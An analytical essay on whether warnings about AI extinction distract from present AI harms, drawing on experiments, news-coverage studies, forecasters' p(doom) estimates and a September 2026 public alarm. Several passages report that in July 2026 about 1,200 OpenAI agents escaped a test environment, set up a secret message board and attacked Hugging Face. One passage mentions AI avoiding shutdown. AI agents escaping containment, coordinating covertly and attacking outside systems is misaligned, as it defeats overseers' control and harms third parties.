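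- California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content, but vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

The point about ChatGPT is persuasive. The veto is weaker evidence than it looks, because California's legislature had to pass the bill before the governor could veto it, so lawmakers had already spent time on catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues concede that there may be some trade-offs. For instance, removing bias and abuse from a model's training text may help with present harms but do nothing to prevent extinction.

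### The Zurich experiments

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim about public concern in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three online experiments in 2024, they randomly divided 10,800 people into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and the control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines differed in content but not in tone.

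Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be. The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the average ratings.

| What people rated | February (3,000 Americans) | May (1,500 Americans, 1,500 Britons) | June (4,800 Americans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm, from 1 to 5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
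| AI's capability to cause immediate harm, from 1 to 5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm, from 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm, from 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would probably look like successes even if the headlines had no effect, so the researchers corrected for this. After the correction, three results in the table are clearly significant: both increases for existential harm, and the February increase for immediate harm. People who read about extinction took extinction more seriously, and in February they also took immediate harms a little more seriously.

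The drop of 0.42 in May is the only result that supports crowding out, and it narrowly misses significance after the adjustment. It did not reappear in June. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests the true effect in June was between −0.2 and +0.4, which is hard to reconcile with a drop of 0.42. But the June experiment had no British participants, so it can't rule out that Britons react differently.

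People thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought immediate harms were more likely, whichever headlines they had read. They rated the impact of both about the same. The scale stopped at ten, so even people who pictured the death of everyone on Earth had little room to rate it as worse than biased software.

These experiments are good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make people stop caring about present harms, but much weaker evidence about newsrooms and legislatures. Someone filling in a survey can rate every danger nine out of ten, but a front page has room for only a few stories. The control group read nothing, whereas in a newspaper an extinction story replaces another story. Asking about immediate harms also reminded people of them, and part of the worry is that nobody will be reminded. In the university's own account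 of the study, which SciTechDaily republished as *Today's AI Risks Are Scarier Than Doomsday Predictions, Study Finds* (2025), Hoes was suitably careful, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones. During the pandemic, too, people talked less about climate change without becoming much less worried about it.

### How much AI news is about extinction

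If extinction warnings crowd AI's other harms out of the news, they should take up a lot of the coverage. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, studied English-language articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They searched for 40 terms, such as "chatbot" and "facial recognition", and managed to download 31,252 articles. They then used OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick out the articles that described effects of AI and summarise the negative effects. This produced 36,793 descriptions of harm from 12,385 articles, nearly two-thirds of them American.

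GPT-4o then sorted the harms into the seven categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database that combines 56 earlier classifications of AI risks. The researchers checked its work against 300 harms they had sorted by hand, and it scored 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The percentages below add up to more than 100 because one article can describe several kinds of harm.

| Kind of risk | All articles | Lowest country | Highest country |
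|---|---|---|---|
| Social, economic and environmental harm | 36% | Israel, 25% | South Africa, 45% |
| Malicious use, such as fraud and propaganda | 33% | United States, 31% | Australia, 39% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 20% | India, 16% | Israel, 26% |
| AI safety, failures and limitations | 19% | Australia, 14% | Israel, 21% |
| Misinformation | 19% | Israel, 15% | Australia, 22% |
| Privacy and security | 15% | United States, 14% | Israel, 19% |
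| Overreliance on AI and loss of human control over decisions | 9% | Israel, 6% | United Kingdom, 11% |

Extinction has no category of its own. Articles about an AI turning against people would come under "safety and failures", along with articles about chatbots that make simple mistakes. Even if every article in that category were about extinction, they would make up less than a fifth of the total. A few more may be under "malicious use", which includes weapons that could cause mass harm.

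An earlier study by the same team, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), does count existential risk separately. It covers 16,312 articles from 27 countries over the same period.

| Subject | Share of articles on AI's harms |
|---|---|
| Economic harm | 25.3% |
| Deception and manipulation | 18.5% |
| Privacy | 13.6% |
| Discrimination and bias | 13.0% |
| Existential risk | 7.2% |
| Environmental harm | 1.9% |

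Existential risk had a slightly larger share in right-leaning outlets (9.1 per cent) than in left-leaning ones (6.8 per cent). GPT-4o was less accurate at this more detailed sorting, but it identified at least 70 per cent of the existential harms in the test sample. Even if it missed three in ten and all those it found were correct, the true overall share would be only about 10 per cent. Extinction therefore did not dominate AI news in these years, but it got about four times as many articles as AI's environmental harm, so people worried about the energy and water that data centres use have more reason to complain than people worried about jobs.

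Allaham and colleagues compared news coverage with the academic documents behind the MIT database, which pay more attention to technical failures. Misinformation ranks last of the seven categories in those documents, although 46 per cent of them mention it. In the news it is almost level with third place, at 19 per cent. Only the rankings are worth comparing, because a document written to list AI's risks will mention more of them than a news report. Still, the difference is evidence against the idea that journalists are more preoccupied than researchers with exotic dangers.

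An average article count over 34 months could hide a few weeks in the spring of 2023 when extinction crowded out much else. Article counts also don't reflect how many people read each article, which varies greatly. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* reports that an essay by the investor Ian Hogarth on "God-like AI" was the most-read story on the *Financial Times* website on the day it came out. If readers choose the extinction stories, these could take up a much larger share of the public's attention than of the newspaper's coverage. According to Nieman Lab, the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt has documented journalism that puts such claims first and so diverts attention from problems like discrimination, though her examples don't establish how often this happens.

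More recent research gives a similar picture, though it measures different things. *Disappointment or hype* (2026) found that three leading American newspapers emphasised everyday uses and current effects of AI over speculative futures. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, compared 12,924 articles from North America, China, India and the Middle East and found a "cautionary bias" in the North American ones. But an article can be cautionary about lost jobs or faked videos without mentioning extinction.

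The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, counts AI incidents and hazards reported in the news. By December 2026, its monitor listed about 19,500 of them, and they had become a smaller share of all AI news. Their share would fall if extinction warnings were crowding them out, but it would also fall if journalists wrote more about AI companies' products and share prices. The list also includes warnings, such as one in December about a possible worldwide collapse in asset prices, so it doesn't measure present harms alone. In *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026), the OECD sorted the reports into 14 themes and found that some were gaining share of coverage while others were losing it, so present harms also compete with each other for space.

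Both of Allaham and colleagues' counts end almost two years before September 2026, when fears that AI would wipe out humanity were "surging" (Brumfiel, 2026, *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat*). We therefore can't use the 7 per cent share from 2022 to 2024 to estimate the share in a week like that.

### Policies, searches, followers, funding and older causes

The year 2023 offers a different kind of test, because extinction warnings suddenly became prominent that spring. If they drew attention away from other concerns, there should have been signs of it in the following months. Swoboda and colleagues rely on several pieces of evidence from that period, and each has a weakness.

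New policies suggest that governments had not forgotten present harms. In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI, since rescinded by President Donald Trump, that dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as larger dangers. Members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, elections and workers' rights, though introducing a bill takes far less effort than passing one. But at the British government's AI Safety Summit that November, three of the four sessions about risks related to existential risk. The organisers said that other international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with matters such as bias. None of this shows what governments would have done without the warnings.

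Google searches for people and organisations that work on present harms mostly held steady or rose after the warnings. A statistical analysis of searches from January 2022 onwards tried to separate the effect of interest in extinction from that of interest in AI generally. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a search term normally fluctuates), searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by about 0.3 standard deviations, and searches for "copyright" fell by about 0.3. For most other terms, the effect could have been zero. The analysis relies on the doubtful assumption that no hidden cause, such as one big news story, affected both kinds of search. Searches for "copyright" also cover much more than AI.

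Several well-known critics of extinction warnings, including the linguist Emily Bender and Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, gained Twitter followers faster in the same months. But following someone takes little effort, and people can follow both sides. Some of the new followers may also have come for the argument about extinction, so the critics could have gained an audience without drawing more attention to present harms.

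Funding is better evidence, because a foundation can't spend the same dollar twice. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, roughly four times as much per year as its 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. In November ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. These examples make a collapse in funding unlikely, but they cover only a few donors. Foundations can also take months to decide on a grant, so a change in priorities might not have shown up by the end of 2023.

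The last comparison is with environmental causes. If distant dangers always drew attention away from present ones, campaigns about climate change should have made people neglect air pollution, which contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide. Rich countries mostly cleaned up their air first and turned to the climate afterwards, and exposure to outdoor pollution has continued to fall there. In poorer countries it has hardly changed in the past decade. Exposure might have fallen faster everywhere without the climate campaigns, so the comparison proves little. The comparison may also be a poor guide to AI, because most people who worry about the distant effects of climate change also worry about the present ones, whereas many people who worry about biased algorithms think extinction by AI is a fantasy.

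This evidence makes it unlikely that extinction warnings caused a large, immediate loss of attention to AI's present harms. A smaller or slower loss could easily have gone unnoticed, especially in legislatures, where time is limited. The British summit gives the critics some support there.

### Dangers that resemble films

Extinction by AI might get too much attention even if it took none away from AI's other harms. In *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, Agar and Vilaça (2025) compare the threat of extinction by AI to the Siberian tiger. Conservationists find it easy to raise concern about tigers but much harder to raise it about the sandy blind mole-rat, which is also endangered. Agar and Vilaça think people similarly worry more readily about Skynet, the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films, than about climate change, which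 in rich countries often looks like bad weather.

They distinguish two kinds of reason why worry about a danger might grow. New evidence is an intrinsic reason, and anything else, such as a popular film, is an extrinsic one. Their example is *The Last of Us*, a television series in which a fungus nearly wipes out humanity. A study showing that the fungus had started to infect mice would be a reason to fear it, but the series is not. They accept that ChatGPT was an intrinsic reason to worry somewhat more about superintelligence. But they suspect that part of the increase in worry came from Hollywood, and that this increase leaves people less worried about the climate.

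A scholar interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* similarly said that the vivid stories in books on superintelligence make the subject easy to talk about, but that this doesn't mean it poses the greatest risk.

Agar and Vilaça are right that a film is not evidence. But to show that people worry *too much*, they would need to know roughly how much worry the danger deserves, and they decline to estimate its probability. An extrinsic cause, such as a film, can also correct a mistake. They say that *The Day After Tomorrow*, despite its absurd plot about a sudden ice age, raised concern about climate change closer to where they think it should be. *The Terminator* might have done the same for AI, or it might have made a real danger easier to dismiss. The claim that worry about Skynet reduces worry about the climate also depends on the finite pool of worry, for which the evidence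 is weak. And in the Zurich experiments, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, so the films have not convinced them that Skynet is the more probable danger.

### Whether agreement about the risk would end the dispute

Much of the argument about distraction may be a disagreement about how likely extinction is. If everyone put the chance at one in ten, few people would mind if newspapers ran somewhat fewer articles about biased software, but at one in a billion, even a small drop in that coverage would seem too much.

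Under the formula for the benefit of attention, whether extinction coverage is worthwhile depends heavily on how likely extinction is. Suppose the coverage removes one ten-thousandth of the risk to 8 billion people, but crowds out other coverage that would have saved 1,000 lives. If the chance of extinction is one in ten, the extinction coverage saves 80,000 expected lives, far more than the 1,000 lost. If the chance is one in a million, it saves less than one. The coverage is worthwhile only if the chance is above one in 800, so the two sides could agree on how much it crowds out and still reach opposite conclusions.

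Agreeing on the probability would therefore settle much of the dispute, but probably not all of it. Marcus thinks that warnings mainly make AI companies richer. If he is right and public attention averts none of the danger, then even a one-in-ten chance would not justify the loss of other coverage. Jecker and colleagues could accept the arithmetic and still object that most of the 1,000 lives belonged to people the public already neglects.

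## The public alarm of September 2026 over AI researchers' estimates

In September 2026 millions of people learned how likely some AI researchers thought human extinction was. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning. He wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Two days later the post had over 150 million views, according to *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026).

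Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure of competition, though he did not call it fake. He argued that researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had spent only four months at Anthropic and had left two months before he would have received any shares. He still had a stake in OpenAI. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead but was worried that it would have to cut corners later. This is milder than his post's claim that neither company was acting responsibly.

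Then Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, many people took his comments for either a public-relations blunder or an attempt to market Anthropic through fear just before its shares went on sale. Admitting the lack of a plan is an unusual way to attract investors, though Marcus would answer that they mainly hear how powerful the technology is.

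Earlier warnings had made much the same argument to far fewer people. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares Coxon's post with one by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI over safety in May 2024. Leike's post got 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026, got about 1 million in two days. Lichtenberg thinks Coxon's timing was better because many Americans were by then angry with the industry about data centres and electricity bills. Forlini also points to an incident in July, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

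A claim can also spread because it is already popular. Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein describe an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and then repeat it to others. Lichtenberg notes that a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. Coxon's post got about 25 times as many views as Leike's, but that doesn't make it any more likely to be true.

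Politicians responded within days. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, called the risk "scary as hell". Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. A former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty. Neither company immediately answered the Associated Press's questions, according to Huamani (2026) in *'Gambling with our lives'*.

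### What each estimate referred to

Journalists soon collected other estimates under the name p(doom), a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Axios, Lichtenberg and The Spectator's *AI, not climate change, is the greatest threat to mankind* (2026) quoted most of the figures below. The figures refer to different events and periods, although they look alike in a headline.

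| Who | Event | Chance | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | AI kills all humans | Above 10% | The next ten years |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Extinction in some reports, "catastrophe" in others | 10–20% | Not stated |
| Elon Musk | AI "risk", not defined further | Up to 20% | Not stated |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% | Not stated |
| AI researchers in a 2023 survey | Extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power | Median 5%, mean 14.4% | The next 100 years |

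Coxon gave no probability at all. His "could" is compatible with any chance above zero, and many readers will have supplied their own.

The Spectator published its article on 4 September, four days before Coxon's post. It applies the likelihood standard strictly. It asks newspapers for "proportion" and argues that if AI's builders put the odds of catastrophe at one in four, AI deserves at least as much space as a three-week heatwave. But the article treats Amodei's 25 per cent as the chance that nobody will be alive in 2040, when things could go really, really badly and still leave most people alive. It also describes the survey's one in twenty as a chance of losing humanity "very soon", although the question covered a century.

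The period an estimate covers makes a large difference. If Hubinger's 10 per cent applied to every decade until 2100, the chance of extinction by then would be about 54 per cent. The risk probably would not be constant, since most people who fear superintelligence expect the danger to peak around the time someone builds it. Still, a reader who sees Hubinger's 10 per cent beside the survey's 5 per cent could easily think he is only twice as worried as his colleagues.

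### The argument that the numbers are too unreliable

Arvind Narayanan, who discussed forecasts with Kokotajlo on the 2024 podcast, and his colleague Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore all such figures. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a probability has no authority unless a method justifies it. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the past accidents of similar drivers, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has ever happened. People have tried to learn from animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but neither shows how likely someone is to build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

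A good theory can sometimes make up for missing examples. Astronomers have never observed an impact large enough to end civilisation, but they can count small ones and use physics to work out how often a large one should occur. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and politics, so AI researchers' estimates, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers", depend on personal judgment.

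Their main evidence is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, held in late 2022. After the participants had spent months trying to persuade each other, the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. An editor who gave dangers space in proportion to their likelihood would therefore give this one about eight times as much space using the experts' estimate as using the superforecasters'. The participants' written explanations don't help an editor choose between the estimates, because according to Narayanan and Kapoor they are mostly speculation that anyone might offer.

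People usually decide which forecaster to trust by looking at past predictions, but this fails for very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is just as good, except that he never gives a probability below 1 per cent. The second would rate a one-in-a-million danger as one in a hundred. For most events the two would give identical answers. Under one standard scoring method, telling them apart with confidence would take about a hundred million predictions.

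This is a strong case against treating anyone's p(doom) as a measurement. It is equally strong against confident reassurance, since no track record could show that an estimate of one in a million is right. Narayanan and Kapoor nevertheless conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the danger. A reader objects in the comments that uncertainty "cuts both ways", and that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be sure that restrictions are unnecessary.

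Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to limit other people's freedom, while Price's rule puts it on whoever wants to ignore a possible catastrophe. Uncertainty alone can't decide between these positions, because they differ over which mistake is worse. But Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mainly about laws. A newspaper article about extinction doesn't stop anyone from releasing an AI model, so an estimate too weak to justify a ban might still justify reporting that the people who build AI are worried.

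### Eleven worried forecasters and eleven sceptics

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a second project to find out why people disagree so much. It recruited 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. For eight weeks they read background material, argued online and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31.

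The two groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Over the course of their discussions, the worried group's median fell from 25 to 20 per cent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. The worried group still thought a catastrophe more than 160 times as likely as the sceptics did.

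Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Different expectations about the next few years don't explain much of it either. One of the most informative questions the participants found was whether independent testers would conclude before 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, the researchers expected the answer to close only about 5 per cent of the gap. The groups were much closer about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance, and the worried group 40 per cent, that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or widespread misery. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how soon AI might cause serious harm, and whether that harm would be bad enough to count as an existential catastrophe.

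The institute chose people because they disagreed strongly, so the study can't show how divided experts are in general. The 2023 survey in the table, which came a few months later, included far more researchers. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust the survey because researchers worried about AI may have been more willing to answer it. Averaging many guesses doesn't remove a bias that the people guessing share.

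Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates during the 2023 project. Three of them said they did so because they had noticed politicians and the public paying more attention to AI risk since the release of GPT-4. Their estimates, like the flood forecast in the levee town, already included the reaction they expected.

It is hard to define what the risk from AI would be if nobody responded to it. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay points out that an asteroid will follow its path whether or not anyone acts, so astronomers can calculate the danger before considering the response. But AI exists only because people build it, and companies try to make it controllable anyway because customers want products that follow instructions, so there is no clear line between ordinary engineering and the response to the danger.

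### Whether not knowing is a reason for caution

Both sides have used aliens to make their point. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how people would react if they announced an 80 per cent chance that aliens would land within ten years. People would rightly ignore the number and ask for evidence. Byrnes imagines an approaching alien fleet that is already visible through telescopes, so people should worry about it even without a number.

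In Byrnes's example, a sceptic could build a model from cases where one species on Earth wiped out another. The model would fit an alien fleet badly. But if it were good enough to make the aliens a recognised threat, he argues, it should be good enough to do the same for AI, which may have a lot in common with a new intelligent species.

Since 2023 the danger from AI has become somewhat easier for people to see. The Spectator describes how about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other set up a secret message board in July 2026 and used it to organise the attack on Hugging Face. People can conclude from this, without a p(doom), that a leading company can lose control of its models for a while. But the attack doesn't show how likely it is that a later loss of control would kill everyone, and it gives no reason to prefer an estimate of 20 per cent to one of 0.12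 per cent.

A reader who can't choose between the sceptical and the worried forecasters still has a reason for caution after allowing for error, as Price asks sceptics to do. Suppose the reader thinks the sceptics are 95 per cent likely to be right and the worried forecasters 5 per cent likely. The reader's own estimate should then be 0.95 × 0.12 per cent plus 0.05 × 20 per cent, or about 1.1 per cent. That is more than nine times the sceptics' figure, although the reader almost entirely agrees with them. With 8 billion people alive, it means about 89 million expected deaths.

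The calculation depends on the 5 per cent weight given to the worried forecasters, and a reader who gave every frightening estimate the same weight would be afraid of far too much. AI researchers deserve more weight than a stranger predicting an alien landing, because they know the technology and some of their predictions have come true. How much more is again a matter of judgment.

### Why poorly understood dangers look larger

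People who study existential risks tend to worry most about the ones that are hardest to analyse. In *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*, the researcher Ben Garfinkel explains how this could happen even if everyone reasons well. Suppose several dangers each seem, at first, to have a 10 per cent chance of being a major threat to humanity. Nine times out of ten, a thorough investigation would show that a danger is smaller than people feared. But investigators can study only some of the dangers this closely. Worry about those will usually fall, while the estimate for each of the others stays at 10 per cent.

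Garfinkel's example of a danger that shrank is overpopulation. In the 1960s and 1970s many serious people feared that it would soon cause a catastrophe, and he thinks someone hearing their arguments for the first time could reasonably have given them a 10 per cent chance of being right. Climate change is fairly easy to study, because scientists have tested models and records of past changes. Garfinkel writes that people studying AI have had to rely on loose analogies and on systems that may be very different from future ones.

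He doesn't conclude that people are wrong to worry more about AI. In the discussion below the essay, he compares the dangers to two slot machines, each with a 90 per cent chance of never paying out. A gambler telephones the manufacturer of one and learns that it never pays out. The other has no label, so the gambler can't check it. It makes sense to keep playing the unlabelled machine, even though it will probably never pay out either.

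One commenter thought 10 per cent was far too high a starting point, because countless things might briefly look dangerous. Even if one in 100 of them were certain to kill everyone and the rest each had a 1 per cent risk, the average would be only about 2 per cent. Garfinkel replied that he meant only the few most plausible dangers. For many others, such as the collapse of honeybee populations, he would start below 1 per cent.

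If Garfinkel is right, an editor who allots space according to experts' estimates of risk will favour whatever the experts understand least. The Spectator does this when it says that the lowest figure from AI experts is probably scarier than the worst from climate scientists, who have studied their danger for longer and with better data. Garfinkel's argument is a good reason to fund research into AI risk, because more information will probably reduce the worry but might show that people should worry much more.

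### Whether the warnings come from one small community

A dozen people's estimates are weaker evidence if they got them from each other. Freethink complains that journalists quote predictions of AI catastrophe without mentioning the two overlapping movements behind many of them. Rationalists gather around the web forum LessWrong and try to improve their reasoning. Effective altruists try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. A few very rich donors, including Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, have paid for much of the work on extinction by AI.

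Open Philanthropy, a foundation that Moskovitz funds, paid for the Forecasting Research Institute's second project, and the worried participants came through the foundation's staff and the wider effective altruism movement. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment to the cause, and that people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers.

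Freethink asks journalists to report who is giving a warning, what ideas shaped it and who pays for their work. That is reasonable and would take only a sentence or two. But knowing where a belief came from doesn't show that it is false. The astronomers who track asteroids are a small community too, and people trust them because others can check their measurements. In September 2026, reporters could probably have helped readers most by saying whether Hubinger's figure came from a calculation, an experiment or a hunch.

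### What the public could do about it

Forlini judges Coxon's post by the reaction it calls for. She writes that a friend who covers the arts asked her what to do about the coming AI apocalypse, and that Coxon hadn't said. He named no project to shut down and no law to pass, and he produced no documents. He urged other researchers to "call for different conditions". The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz predicted that such a vague warning would increase fear and lead to "terrible policy". Forlini is less severe, and thinks the post may make it easier for other insiders to speak up.

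A warning doesn't need to include remedies if other people are already proposing some, and by September they were. Coxon could have helped readers by pointing to one of these proposals. The lack of documents is a more serious weakness, because outsiders couldn't check his claim that the companies were behaving irresponsibly.

There is some evidence that warning of extinction is a poor way to get people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) looked for messages about AI that would make people sign a petition or contact their representatives. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each participant answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall,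 and last or second to last in most groups.

The method can only rank messages against each other, so one theme would have come last even if all 18 messages would have moved people to act. Also, nobody in the test had to sign or write anything. Trippenbach and colleagues work for organisations that campaign on AI policy, but they share the worry about extinction, so the result probably disappointed them.

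They explain it partly by people's tendency to avoid thinking about their own death, and suggest that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with the message. The events of the following September count against that explanation, since few posts on any subject have reached so many people. That reach doesn't refute the test itself, because looking at a post is not a political act. In the 63-country climate trial, too, alarm increased sharing but not effort. And if Lichtenberg is right that anger over data centres and electricity bills made people more receptive, everyday concerns were helping the warning about extinction to spread.

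### What came before the post and what came after

The main calls to slow AI down began before Coxon. ControlAI, a British campaign group, had been collecting politicians' signatures since December 2024, and The Spectator reports that 125 politicians had signed its statement on extinction before the alarm started. In June 2026, Amodei complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move far too slowly for AI. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the American government for tools to slow AI development if necessary (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*).

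Within four days of Coxon's post, Amodei had published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on companies to slow down. Other leading developers backed it, White reported on 14 September in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*. Anthropic's co-founders had already signed the July letter, and the company had been dealing with the summer's security incidents, so Coxon's post may have brought the essay forward, changed its tone or had no effect on it.

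Some lawmakers wanted more than a slowdown. Common Dreams' *'Hit the Brakes'* (2026) reports demands for a ban on superintelligence and for laws making companies liable for harm. The government as a whole showed less urgency. Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*, called agreement on federal rules "almost unimaginable this year" and described President Trump as uninterested in worrying about dystopian risks. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) found that neither Trump nor Congress was in a hurry.

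The White House took some steps that autumn. Amodei mentions a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, announced around a state visit in September, and a White House accord on superintelligence that recommended outside evaluators inside AI companies. Governments prepare state visits long in advance, so a post on X may have had little influence on the hotline in particular.

By late October the warnings were also annoying the people they were meant to persuade. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reported that politicians had begun to see the industry's leaders as a serious political liability. This drawback of publicity can't be seen in a forecast, because a senator may agree that the danger is real and still want to avoid the people describing it.

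### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, Amodei set out what a law might contain:

- Companies would have to assess the risks of their models.
- Outsiders would test the models and audit the companies.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with much the same access as employees.
- Companies would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
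- The government could block training that it considered too risky.

Amodei considers a general pause neither possible nor desirable, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. He also rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how people build and govern it. His own estimate of 25 per cent can therefore only be a guess about how they will behave.

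The lighter measures on this list make sense at much lower estimates of the risk than the heavier ones, just as research does compared with a halt to AI development. Suppose testing and evaluation would remove a thousandth of the risk of extinction and impose a burden equivalent to 1,000 deaths. They would be worthwhile, by the formula for the benefit of attention, if the risk were above one in 8,000, which is lower than even the sceptical forecasters' estimate of 0.12 per cent. Suppose the waiting periods would remove a hundredth of the risk but do harm equivalent to a million deaths by delaying medical discoveries. They would be worthwhile only if the risk were above one in 80, so only the worried forecasters should support them.

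These figures are invented, but they show why people with very different forecasts could agree on part of Amodei's list. Narayanan and Kapoor say they favour policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and better testing might well be one of them. One of the sceptical forecasters went further and argued that a 1 per cent chance of losing most of humanity calls for the same policies as a 25 per cent chance.

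The argument in Washington was more about motives than probabilities. Early in December, VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all asked for strict limits on the same day. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets the rules written for its own benefit. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) also raised the suspicion that the companies wanted to protect their position and keep out competitors. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

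The suspicion is reasonable, since large companies can afford lawyers and auditors more easily than small ones. But Anthropic has let outside evaluators in without waiting for a law, and Amodei's rules are for companies with the most advanced models. Limiting how fast those companies can go would give smaller rivals time to catch up, while expensive tests for every newcomer would hold them back. Whether the suspicion is fair therefore depends largely on how advanced a company's models must be before the rules apply.
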